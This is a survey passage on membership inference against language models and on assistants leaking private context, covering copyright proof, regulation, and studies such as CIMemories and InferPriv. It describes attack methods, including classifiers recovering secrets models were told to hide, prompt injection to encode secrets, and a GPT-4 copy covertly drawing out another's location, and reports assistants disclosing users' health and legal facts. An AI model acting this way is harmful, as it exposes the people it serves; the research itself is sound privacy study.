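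This attack needs the loss on every token, which many commercial services don't provide. Chen, Ma and colleagues' *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) needs only the model's answers. They collected texts from after the models' training cutoffs and fine-tuned the models on half of each dataset. They had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each text, and called the text a member if the fine-tuned model answered at least two correctly. The AUC averaged 0.873 over six models and was 0.950 for GPT-4o.

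A quiz tests whether a model can answer questions about the facts in a text, so it would flag a text even if the model had learned those facts from another source. It is also too imprecise for an attacker who needs few false positives, because with four options per question, random guessing gets two or more of four questions right 26% of the time.

### Beyond the models tested

Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA, the strongest attack, on models with up to a billion parameters, and it has required too much compute to run on much larger ones. In their tests, larger models leaked more when the dataset stayed the same size, but not consistently when it grew with the model. Developers normally train larger models on more data, so these results can't be extrapolated to models with many more parameters.

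The scores that take little compute have been tested fairly on models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the OLMo benchmark, their average AUC rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. This suggests that size alone won't make these scores effective on ordinary pre-training text, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

Outsiders usually can't check which texts were in the pre-training data of the largest commercial models, so they can't build a fair test. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem only because the researchers chose the fine-tuning data themselves. Neither that high score nor the low scores on small open models measure how much a commercial model reveals about its pre-training data.

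## What an attack score proves about one person's data

A successful attack can support three different conclusions. The first is that the training method leaks, meaning that its models respond differently to members (records in the training data) than to non-members on average. Most membership inference experiments establish this. The second is that a particular record was probably a member, which also depends on what share of the attacker's candidates are members. The third is that someone can prove the record was a member, to a standard that would justify accusing the model's owner. Such proof requires a known false-positive rate, which outsiders usually can't measure.

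### How common members are

In its original evaluation on CIFAR-10, LiRA had a true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its chance of flagging a member was therefore 84 times its chance of flagging a non-member. The table applies these rates to a million candidates.

| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged record is a member |
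|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 42,000 | 500 | 99% |
| One in a hundred | 840 | 990 | 46% |
| One in a thousand | 84 | 999 | 8% |

Most experiments resemble the top row. An insurer that checked everyone in a city of a million against a model trained on 1,000 local patients' records would be in the bottom row, and would be wrong about 92% of the people it flagged. But a flagged person's chance of being one of those patients would still be 8%, up from 0.1% before the check, and an insurer might raise premiums on that basis.

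Even for a very exposed record, a positive result can often be wrong if the record was unlikely to be a member in the first place. Aerni and colleagues' attack detected one such record 99.9% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If that record had a prior chance of membership of one in a thousand, a positive result would be right only half the time.

### A clear average and an unclear document

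Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the difference between an average effect and a conclusion about one document. They used the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose developer also published the training recipe and the order of the training data. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair by coin flip. Then they repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with the chosen documents swapped in. They used the developer's model as the comparison, because its training data was otherwise the same.

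The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. One document from each pair was inserted into the training data once. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2% on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, far more often than chance would explain.

Yet an attacker who had the twin for comparison would flag only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, because the gains varied too much from one document to the next. A flagged document would be a member 79% of the time if half the candidates were members, 17% if one in 20 were, and 0.8% if one in 500 were.

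Some documents were much easier to detect. The attack found 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange when its threshold was set specifically for them. It also found 79% of scientific papers that the model had trained on eight times, though that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

Papers that neither model was trained on also became more probable, because the inserted data contained many other papers from the same archive. Their log-probability rose by 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 gained from training on the paper itself. An attacker who didn't compare the paper with similar non-members could easily mistake the effect of training on related papers for evidence of membership.

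Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They concluded that an attack can identify a group of similar records that the model has memorized, but can't reliably identify which of those records the model trained on. In their courtroom scenario, an accused company discredits an auditor's attack by showing the judge non-members that the attack wrongly flagged.

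### The missing error rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even a much better attack couldn't prove that a commercial model trained on someone's data. To prove that a developer used one of its articles, a newspaper would have to show that the model's behavior would be very unlikely if the developer had left the article out. It therefore needs the attack's false-positive rate, meaning the probability that the attack would flag the article in a model trained without it. Researchers who control the data can estimate this rate by training such models. The newspaper doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

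The newspaper needs to know how often the attack would flag its article across many models trained without it. Running the attack on other articles that the developer can't have used, and counting how many it flags, only measures how one model behaves on those articles. Suppose a model trained without the newspaper's article has a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, depending on chance events in training. On every other article it wasn't trained on, its loss is always 1. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other articles, so its measured false-positive rate would be zero, even though it would wrongly flag the newspaper's article half the time.

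The comparison articles also have to resemble the one in dispute. Articles published after the model's cutoff date differ in subject and style, which also undermined date-based benchmarks. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they help only if the disputed article is from that period. The developer may also have copied the newspaper's site months before the official cutoff, or updated the model after it.

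An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version differs from its drafts, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, but not on the books, would still assign the text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" in it than with "Leo Osborne". The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained the model on the books.

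This argument is convincing about proof, but a positive result could still add to other evidence, such as a record that the developer downloaded the newspaper's archive. It is hard to say how much it should add, because Jebreel and Sánchez found that the actual false-positive rate can be far from the intended one even with identically trained shadow models.

### Tests with a known error rate

Zhang and colleagues also describe a test whose false-positive rate requires no retraining:

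1. Before publishing, choose a record at random from a set of N equally likely alternatives.
2. After the developer releases the model, rank all the alternatives by the model's loss on them.
3. Conclude that the developer used the record if it is among the k with the lowest loss.

If the choice of record had no effect on the training data, the chosen record is no more likely than any other to rank among the top k of N candidates, so the false-positive rate is at most k/N. For example, a newspaper might hide a random nine-digit number in the code of a web page. If the model wasn't trained on that page, the chance that the number ranks among the 1,000 most probable of the billion possibilities is at most one in a million.

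Auditors use planted records in the same way. A hidden number also avoids the Harry Potter problem, because nobody quotes it or writes about it. But the newspaper has to plant it before the developer collects the page, so the test can't help the author of a book that is already published. A developer might also filter out strings that look random, and a number that appears only once in the training data may affect the model too little to rank highly.

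Another option is a watermark. A secret random key divides the vocabulary in two, and the author slightly favors words from one half. A model trained on enough of this text learns the preference. Zhang and colleagues report that a test can detect the preference with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but that share is still far more than any single author contributes to a model trained on the web.

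Extraction works for old texts too. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, unpredictable passage from an article, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, assuming all continuations are about equally likely. A news article can continue in so many ways over a few sentences that this rate is practically zero.

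But the model may have learned the passage from another copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model completed exactly when given the first half. They then removed these sequences from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model still completed about 40% of the sequences when they had removed only exact copies, and about 1% when they had also removed partial matches. The surviving completions came from near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments and predictable patterns such as counting.

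Extracting a passage from a model shows that the model learned it from somewhere, which may be enough for a publisher whose article appears on many sites. Extraction is weaker evidence that a developer used one particular file.

### Pooling many weak signals

An author may care more about whether a developer trained a model on their books at all than about any one paragraph. Dataset inference tests a whole collection by combining weak evidence from many records. Suppose members score on average 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members. An attack on one record would be right about 52% of the time. With 1,000 records in each group, the difference between the two averages would be 2.2 times its standard error, and with 10,000 it would be 7.1 times.

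Maini, Yaghini and Papernot introduced the method in *Dataset Inference* (2021) to help companies show that a rival had stolen their model or data. In their analysis of a simple classifier with 50,000 training records, an attack on a single record was right only about 53% of the time, but a test of the whole dataset would almost never fail. In experiments with image classifiers, they needed only 50 records to identify a stolen model with more than 99% confidence. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022), however, argues that the method can produce false accusations unless the owner reveals many records.

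*LLM Dataset Inference* adapts the idea to text. A writer supplies the suspect texts and comparable texts that were never public. An arbiter uses half of each group to learn which membership scores separate the two groups, then tests on the other half whether the combined scores differ on average. With 1,000 texts, the test detected training data from every part of the Pile at a significance level of 0.1, with no false positives. That level is lenient for an accusation, since a test that wrongly accused one innocent developer in ten would still meet it.

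In the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a false-positive rate of 5%. They needed 14 when the reference model was trained on the same data as the twin in a different order, and 87 when the reference was the public version from before the last stage of training. But when they compared 13 scientific papers that weren't used in training with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers doesn't help, because the difference between the two kinds of text doesn't average out.

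The comparison texts are therefore the weak point. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) says authors rarely have suitable ones and proposes generating them with a language model. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested this and other methods for detecting whether models had trained on benchmark data, and just over 60% of the outcomes were correct. With small datasets, the synthetic approach mostly picked up differences between real and generated text.

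A positive result for a collection also doesn't identify which works the developer used, and a lawsuit may require a list of them. The film company Strike 3, for example, accuses Meta of infringing its copyright in at least 2,396 films. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps the expected share of wrong entries on such a list below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The method ranks each candidate's score against the scores of known non-members, then sets a cutoff for the whole list.

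The guarantee holds only if the known non-members come from the same distribution as the candidates that the developer didn't use. One of their tests used WikiMIA, where all the non-members are recent articles, so the condition held automatically. It would fail if a claimant compared old works with new ones. Even with well-matched texts, the list may be empty. Banaei and colleagues applied a similar procedure with a 5% limit. Their main score identified none of the 4,832 members, even when half the candidates were members. A refined score identified 54 on average.

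### Is the practical danger overstated?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that membership inference seldom threatens anyone in practice. Suppose Alice knows her neighbor's age, job and postcode, and she learns from an attack that a matching record was in the training data. The record might belong to someone else with the same details, so the neighbor can plausibly deny being a member. Alice could rule this out only if the data covered the whole population, but then she would already know that the neighbor was in it. If several records match and their incomes differ, she doesn't learn the neighbor's income either.

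He also cites a review he co-wrote, which found no attack that gives reliable answers with a reasonable amount of computation against an accurate model that doesn't overfit. He concludes that defenses that greatly reduce accuracy, such as differential privacy, may often be unnecessary.

The point about deniability is sound for an attacker who knows only a few details, but much weaker for one who has a genome, a full hospital record or a private letter, because nobody else is likely to have an identical one. Domingo-Ferrer also asks whether Alice can be certain, which is a strict standard, since an employer or insurer may act on a strong suspicion. He accepts that membership reveals a diagnosis when everyone in the data has the same disease.

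Researchers who use attacks as audits instead want to find out how exposed the most vulnerable person could be, so they can give the attack every advantage. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) separates tests that an owner runs before releasing a model from claims that an outsider makes about a released one. An auditor working for the owner knows the training data and can train models with and without a record, so Zhang and colleagues' objection doesn't apply. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) warns that an attack is still unsuitable for auditing if most of its positive findings lack support.

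Worst-case testing makes sense for a model that the owner can't withdraw once it's published, since later attacks may be much stronger. But an audit that exposes one unusual record doesn't show that a real attacker would have that record or any reason to test it. An owner needs evidence about both the worst case and realistic attacks to decide whether a defense is worth the loss of accuracy.

The two sides also differ over reconstruction. Domingo-Ferrer points out that an attacker could in principle recover a dataset by running a membership attack on every possible record, but says this is hopeless for images or text. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that the strategy works for specially constructed data if the attack makes few enough mistakes. For 1,000 training records and a 1% chance that two of them coincide,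 the proof uses at least 100 million candidates. An attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them as members, so the proof requires far more accuracy than LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10.

### Regulators and courts

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data, so a developer has much to gain if a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, addressed this in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* tells regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, either directly from the model or through queries.

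Slides from an EDPB (2025) webinar list membership inference among the attacks that a supposedly anonymous model should resist, along with attribute inference, model inversion and reconstruction. They also mention audits, documentation and how the developer selected data and trained the model, so an attack result is one piece of evidence among several. The regulator is in a better position than Zhang and colleagues' newspaper, because it assesses the developer's own claim and can ask for the developer's tests. A failed attack still doesn't establish anonymity, since a stronger one might succeed.

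In July 2026 the Board adopted more general draft guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The law firm Sidley explains in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If regulators apply this to models, the same model could count as anonymous for a customer who sees only labels and as personal data for a company that holds the parameters and a list of likely members. Regulators could then take into account Domingo-Ferrer's argument about what real attackers know.

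Two US copyright rulings relied on more direct evidence than membership inference. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 decision in Bartz v. Anthropic, about training on books, used documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behavior. Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence concerned training data based on Westlaw's summaries of legal points. The court compared 2,830 questions from that data with the summaries and found strong evidence of copying for 2,243, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The defendant's expert had also conceded some of the copying.

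Plaintiffs have also used extraction. The New York Times, for example, based part of its case against OpenAI on passages that ChatGPT reproduced. Such evidence doesn't settle whether models violate copyright. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, says that lawyers cite his research on memorization to argue both sides.

Ertan and colleagues expect future cases in which the developer admits nothing and the training data stays secret. They tested whether a developer could defeat membership inference by rewriting texts before training on them. They fine-tuned language models on paraphrases, then ran nine attacks using the original wording. The attacks became much less effective, but some leakage remained, and the models still kept the meaning of the texts. A plaintiff who could obtain the developer's files might still find the originals or evidence of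 the rewriting.

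## Leakage from a conversation at inference time

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that she is pregnant, and the assistant stores this in its memory. A few weeks later, her employer's travel coordinator asks whether she can attend a conference and whether the hotel should know about any special needs. The assistant drafts a reply that asks for fully cooked eggs and pasteurized cheese at breakfast and alcohol-free drinks at dinner. The coordinator guesses that she is pregnant, though she hasn't told anyone at work.

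Attacks and defenses that concern training data don't apply here. The model's training ended before she opened her account, so her record was never in D, and a membership attack on it has an advantage of zero. DP-SGD wouldn't have helped her, because it protects only training records.

A reply can be written as r = f(p, c), where p is the current request and c is the context, meaning everything else in the model's input. The context may include the operator's instructions, stored memories, retrieved documents and the conversation so far. This woman's secret is in her own c, although every user can share the same f. Context leakage occurs when a model's output reveals private information from c.

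### When using a secret becomes leaking it

An assistant has to use what people tell it. Replies that didn't depend on c would reveal nothing about it, but they also couldn't give the coordinator the right arrival date. A definition of leakage therefore has to separate acceptable uses of a person's information from unacceptable ones.

Researchers often draw this line with contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains that the theory treats privacy as a matter of whether information flows in a way that suits people's roles, the purpose and the norms of the setting, instead of dividing facts into public and private. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, list five things that matter: who sends the information, whom it concerns, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared.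 In the hotel example, the assistant sends the woman's health information to her employer, though she had shared it in confidence. Sending the same information to her midwife would be appropriate.

According to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), people memorize sensitive information and protect it by judging what to share with whom. A model that has memorized nothing from its training data can still lack this judgment.

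### Memories in the wrong message

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on the theory. It uses ten invented users, each with about 147 personal facts, covering areas such as health, money and legal trouble, and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. GPT-5 labeled which facts each task required and which were inappropriate to share, answering in turn as someone protective of their privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. Only facts with unanimous labels counted. The researchers put all of a user's facts into the context and had various models write the message for each task.

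One draft to a landlord mentioned the suspension of the user's nursing license. Another, for an emergency room, mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500.

The table shows results for six of the eight models. Violations are the share of facts that appeared in at least one message where they were inappropriate, across five drafts of every task. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a message included.

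| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation figures are cumulative across tasks and drafts, not rates per message. A fact with a 1% chance of appearing in any one draft has an 87% chance of appearing in at least one of 200. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks with one draft each, and reached 25.1% only with five drafts per task. For someone who always sends the first draft, 9.6% is more relevant. A cumulative measure still makes sense because nobody can take back a disclosure.

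In another respect, the test is lenient, because the language model that checked the messages counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it explicitly and in full.

The models often chose the right subject but included too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but also 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. Stricter privacy instructions reduced its violations but also made it leave out more of the necessary facts. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness.

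Violations also increased as the memory filled with facts that a task didn't need. Further training can make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful may include stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### What a recipient can work out

Several newer models almost never name a sensitive attribute when instructed to be discreet, but their replies can still give it away. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, measured this as follows:

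1. Give the assistant 27 ordinary memories of an invented user, plus three records that point to one sensitive attribute, such as pregnancy, diabetes, religion or low income.
2. Have it answer a routine message about travel, meals or scheduling.
3. Show the reply to another language model and ask for up to three guesses about the writer's private attributes.
4. Repeat the test without the three records, and subtract the rate of correct guesses.

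The subtraction has the same purpose as comparing members with non-members. It removes what the recipient could have guessed from the user's other memories or by luck. Huang and colleagues also left out tasks where the sensitive records contained an explicit restriction that the reply had to address.

The table shows the results when the assistant was instructed not to overshare. An attribute counts as leaked if any of five replies revealed it.

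| Model | Named directly | Inferred on first guess | Inferred within three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% | 37.4% |

In one case without the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol asked a hotel for a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin, and the recipient's first guess was diabetes. When the memory held no diabetes records, the recipient inferred only that the user was a vegetarian. The cues for pregnancy included requests for fully cooked food, pasteurized products, alcohol-free drinks and easy access to a restroom.

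The gap between the columns is partly due to a narrow definition of direct disclosure, which counts a reply as naming an attribute only if it contains a word from a short list. The list for diabetes includes "diabetic" but not "insulin", and a request for kosher meals doesn't count as naming Judaism. Many people would call such replies disclosures rather than hints. The total leakage is equally serious under either definition, but a better keyword filter might catch some of it.

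The privacy instruction reduced the three-guess rate for GPT-6.1 Sol from 40.8% to 25.2%, and the replies still met about 95% of the users' necessary requirements. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high helped less. Without the privacy instruction, it reduced direct disclosure from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the first-guess rate fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%.

Under the privacy instruction, deleting the attribute's name from the stored records lowered the first-guess rate only from 21.0% to 20.6%. A record that lists insulin and glucose monitors is enough for the model to make the same requests without being asked.

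Huang and colleagues count every such inference as a violation, because the user never chose to share the attribute. Some users would disagree. The pregnant woman may care more about a safe breakfast than about what the coordinator thinks, and contextual integrity doesn't settle whether the inference violates her privacy unless we know what she wants.

### The predicate inference game

The cues in *InferPriv* are visible to any attentive reader. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, ask whether replies also contain patterns that only a trained classifier could detect. They define a game about a predicate φ, which is a yes-or-no question about the context, such as whether the stored memories mention a pregnancy:

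1. Choose a model, draw a context c at random and keep it hidden.
2. Let the attacker send k prompts, one at a time, and read the replies.
3. The attacker wins by correctly guessing the answer φ(c).

The game closely resembles the membership game, in which the attacker has to distinguish a training record from a new record drawn from the same population.

| | Membership game | Predicate inference game |
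|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Whether a record came from D | Whether φ is true of c |
| Evidence | The model f and the record | Replies from f to k prompts |
| Background knowledge | The population of records | The model and the distribution of contexts |
| Examples with known answers | Shadow models trained with and without the record | Contexts written with and without the fact |

The hidden context takes the place of the training set, and the attacker tries to infer a fact about it, such as whether it mentions a pregnancy, as in property inference. The attacker writes many contexts that mention a pregnancy and many that don't, submits them all to the same public model, and trains a classifier on the replies. For each of the victim's replies, the classifier estimates the probability of that reply with and without the fact. The attacker multiplies these probabilities over all k replies and picks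 the more likely answer.

This is the same kind of likelihood test as LiRA, but it doesn't need shadow models like those of Shokri and colleagues. The attacker can query the target model itself with any context, so only the contexts have to be realistic.

Suppose 30% of replies to a dinner invitation mention alcohol-free drinks when the memory records that the user is pregnant, and 10% do when it doesn't. One such reply has a likelihood ratio of 3, and three have a combined ratio of 27. If one user in a hundred is pregnant, three such replies raise the probability that this user is pregnant from 1% to 21%. That estimate is too high if the replies aren't independent. A user who doesn't drink would produce the same cue every time, so the second and third replies add less evidence than the first.

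Fairoze and colleagues tested the attack on the memories of one invented user from *CIMemories*. They put random selections from 15 memories into the context of Claude Opus 4.6 and had it write routine messages. Their classifier, a small language model trained on such messages, predicted whether each memory had been in the context. Its advantage was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that only checked for memories repeated in the text.

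The classifier detected 63.8% of the memories that were present, but it wrongly reported about 32% of the absent ones as present. If half of the memories are present, two-thirds of its positive answers are right. When its false-positive rate was matched to the text judge's 2.4%, the classifier detected 14.0% of the present memories, compared with 8.2% for the judge. The attack therefore detects more memories than a reader would, but it can seldom identify one with high confidence.

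In one example, Claude wrote a message to a performance review committee. Both methods detected a memory about taking four days off for court, which the message repeated. Only the classifier detected a memory that the user had read two books about adoption, which the message never discussed.

The attacker in this experiment knew the exact wording of the 15 possible memories and only had to determine which were present. Someone who knew little about the victim would find it harder to write realistic contexts. The experiment also used only one user profile, so it can't show how much the results vary between people.

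### How hiding a number can reveal it

The strongest results are for secret numbers. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight models a random number and told them to keep it secret. All eight refused every direct request for it. But trained classifiers could infer the number from some models' answers to harmless requests, such as a request for a list of random numbers. They recovered every two-digit secret given to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit secrets given to Claude. These are the best results over many prompts and classifiers. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no detectable leakage for secrets of four or more digits.

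The proposed explanation is that models suppress the secret. A model told to hide the number 47 tends to avoid writing it, even in a list of random numbers where it should be as common as any other, so its absence is a clue. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although this mostly reflects the difference between models that leaked and models that didn't.

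More forceful instructions can therefore backfire. When Claude held two-digit secrets, a classifier got 64% of digits right if the instruction to protect the number was a long, formal policy, and 5% if it was a single terse line. Random guessing would get 10% right. For Gemini, accuracy stayed between 66% and 71% whatever the wording. The classifier was trained under a different instruction from both of Claude's, which may have contributed to the 5% figure.

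This is compatible with the finding that a privacy instruction helps. Suppression requires a specific value to avoid, and Fairoze and colleagues report that a general request for discretion doesn't provide one.

The effect also appears in replies to ordinary requests, not just in lists of numbers. In another test, Claude held a one-digit secret while answering 178 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. After the researchers deleted every digit from the replies, a classifier still identified the secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the secret had apparently changed the wording.

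Fairoze and colleagues also tested an active attacker, who manipulates an assistant into encoding a secret in an innocent-looking reply. This attack also worked, but it is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads. It is therefore weaker evidence about what ordinary replies reveal.

### Guessing traits from what people write

A language model can also reveal personal information about people who have never used one. In *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 inferred that the writer of an online comment was from Melbourne because the comment mentioned waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", an unusual maneuver that drivers make there.

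The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labeled traits such as age, sex, location, occupation and income by hand. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its top three guesses was right for 95.2%. It was about 240 times as fast as the human labelers, at a hundredth of the cost. It had memorized hardly any of the comments, so the result reflects inference rather than recall of training data.

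The 85% accuracy covers only traits that the human labelers were at least fairly certain about, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 could work out 85% of an average person's traits. Many people's comments contain no useful clues. The low cost matters more than the accuracy, because it allows one person to profile thousands of others.

Removing explicit details from the comments gave limited protection. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only from about 86% to 55% after a commercial tool deleted names, places, dates and numbers but left dialect and local habits in the text. The models also rarely refused to help. Google's refused most often, at 10.7% of requests.

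The hook turn inference, like the one about Terry Gross's height, combines a harmless remark with a general fact, so membership inference can't measure the risk. In the hook turn example, the attacker supplies the context and the model does what the attacker asks. This differs from the hotel case in *InferPriv*, where the assistant is supposed to serve the person it exposes.

A chatbot could also be designed to draw out such clues. In simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 chat pleasantly with another while secretly trying to learn its location, age and sex. It guessed correctly 59% of the time, even though the other copy was instructed not to reveal them.

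### More than memorization

Mireshghallah and Li argue that privacy research has focused on the wrong risks. They classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025:

| Kind of leak | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training data, including membership inference | 48.4% |
| Chats exposed by the provider's policies or security failures | 43.6% |
| Traits inferred from text or images | 5.8% |
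| Context leakage, including through agents and retrieval | 2.0% |
| Scattered public facts collected by a model | 0.2% |

They consider word-for-word memorization of pretraining data an overrated danger, since attacks that exploit it have had limited success. By contrast, assistants now have access to people's email, files and messages, and can send text to others. Conversations can also leak without the model's involvement. In January 2025, security researchers found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with over a million lines of logs, including chat histories.

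Paper counts show where researchers have worked, not where people have suffered harm. A risk can attract many papers because it is easy to measure, or few because it is new, and context leakage hardly existed as a practical problem in 2016. The argument is more convincing about what the standard measures leave out. A company could show that membership attacks on its model fail and that its training satisfies differential privacy, yet its assistant could still tell a landlord about a user's legal problems.

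Mireshghallah and Li do accept that fine-tuning creates a real danger of training data leakage, and cite an estimate that it raises memorization from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%.

### Retrieved documents and prompt examples

Some systems combine features of both kinds of leakage. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system copies relevant documents from the operator's private database into the context before answering a question. An attacker may want to know whether a particular document, such as a patient's file, is in the database. *DCMI* (2025) defines this as membership inference with the database in place of the training set, and considers attackers who know as much as a sample of the database or almost nothing about it, as well as those in between.

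The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) needs no shadow model. The attacker already has the document and asks the system ordinary questions about the document's subject. Another language model splits the answers into claims and checks whether the document supports each one. If the document is in the database, the system is likely to retrieve it and base its answers on it. Otherwise, the answers tend to be vague, wrong or "I don't know".

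With five questions per document, the attack had an AUC of up to 0.991 on collections of scientific and medical texts. An earlier attack that normally uses about 30 questions reached 0.915. Attacks on pretraining data do far worse in fair tests. The difference is probably because the model's input contains the full text of a retrieved document.

Common defenses, such as rewording the question or adding noise to the answers, left the attack's AUC at around 0.90 in tests on one model. The questions are hard to detect because they look normal. GPT-4 flagged about 6% of them, and a specialized detector caught more but had a false-positive rate of up to 88%.

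An operator may also include a few solved examples in the prompt to show the model what to do, and these may come from real customers. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) found that its attacks worked best when the prompt held a single example, and that an example's position in the prompt also mattered. Adding more examples reduced the leakage from two of the four attacks.

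The attack's success also depends on how the server picks the examples. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) notes that if the server picks them at random, the one an attacker is asking about will rarely be in the prompt. A server that picks the examples most similar to the question removes this obstacle, because an attacker can submit the suspected example as the question.

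DP-SGD doesn't protect the database or the prompt, but deletion is much easier than with training data. Once the operator removes a patient's file from the database, the system can't retrieve it for the next question, whereas removing a record's influence from a trained model may require retraining.

### When a chat becomes training data

A conversation can also move from the context c into the training data D. Mireshghallah and Li found that in September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all trained on consumers' chats by default, with exceptions for some paid plans. Users could opt out, but rating a reply could still let the provider use the whole conversation.

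If the pregnant woman's provider trains its next model on her chats, she becomes a member of the training set. The hotel request reveals her secret only to those who read the request, but a model that has memorized the secret could reveal it to anyone who can query the model. DP-SGD now helps against this second leak, provided that its guarantee covers all her conversations together and not just one message.

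Researchers can study this case by planting conversations in training data. *Hubble* (2025) inserted biographies and chats into pretraining data to measure how models memorize them, and notes that memorization works differently in fine-tuning. A provider that fine-tunes on recent chats may therefore expose them more than a provider that mixes them into a huge pretraining set.

### Where the secret sits and what protects it

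| Leak | Location of the secret | What the attacker needs | Most direct protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership in training data | D, through the parameters | The record, access to the model and often shadow models | Differential privacy |
| Fact stated or implied in a reply | Context | The reply and general knowledge | Keeping the fact out of the context |
| Fact detectable only by a classifier | Context | Replies, access to the same model and realistic contexts | Keeping the fact out of the context |
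| Membership in a retrieval database | Database, then context | The document and permission to ask questions | Restricting access or deleting the document |
| Trait inferred from someone's writing | The text itself | The text and any capable model | Publishing fewer clues |

The attacks also differ in how much compute or money they need. LiRA takes too much compute to run on the largest language models. A coordinator who reads a hotel request spends nothing. A classifier for a two-digit secret cost between about $3 and $520 in queries, depending on the model, and the attacker can reuse it on every user of that model.

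Keeping a memory out of the context is the most reliable protection, because a reply can't depend on something that isn't in the model's input. Huang and colleagues suggest passing on only the memories that a task needs, though they didn't test this. Such a filter would also have to remove indirect evidence. If it removed the note about the pregnancy but kept a receipt for prenatal vitamins, the assistant might make the same requests.

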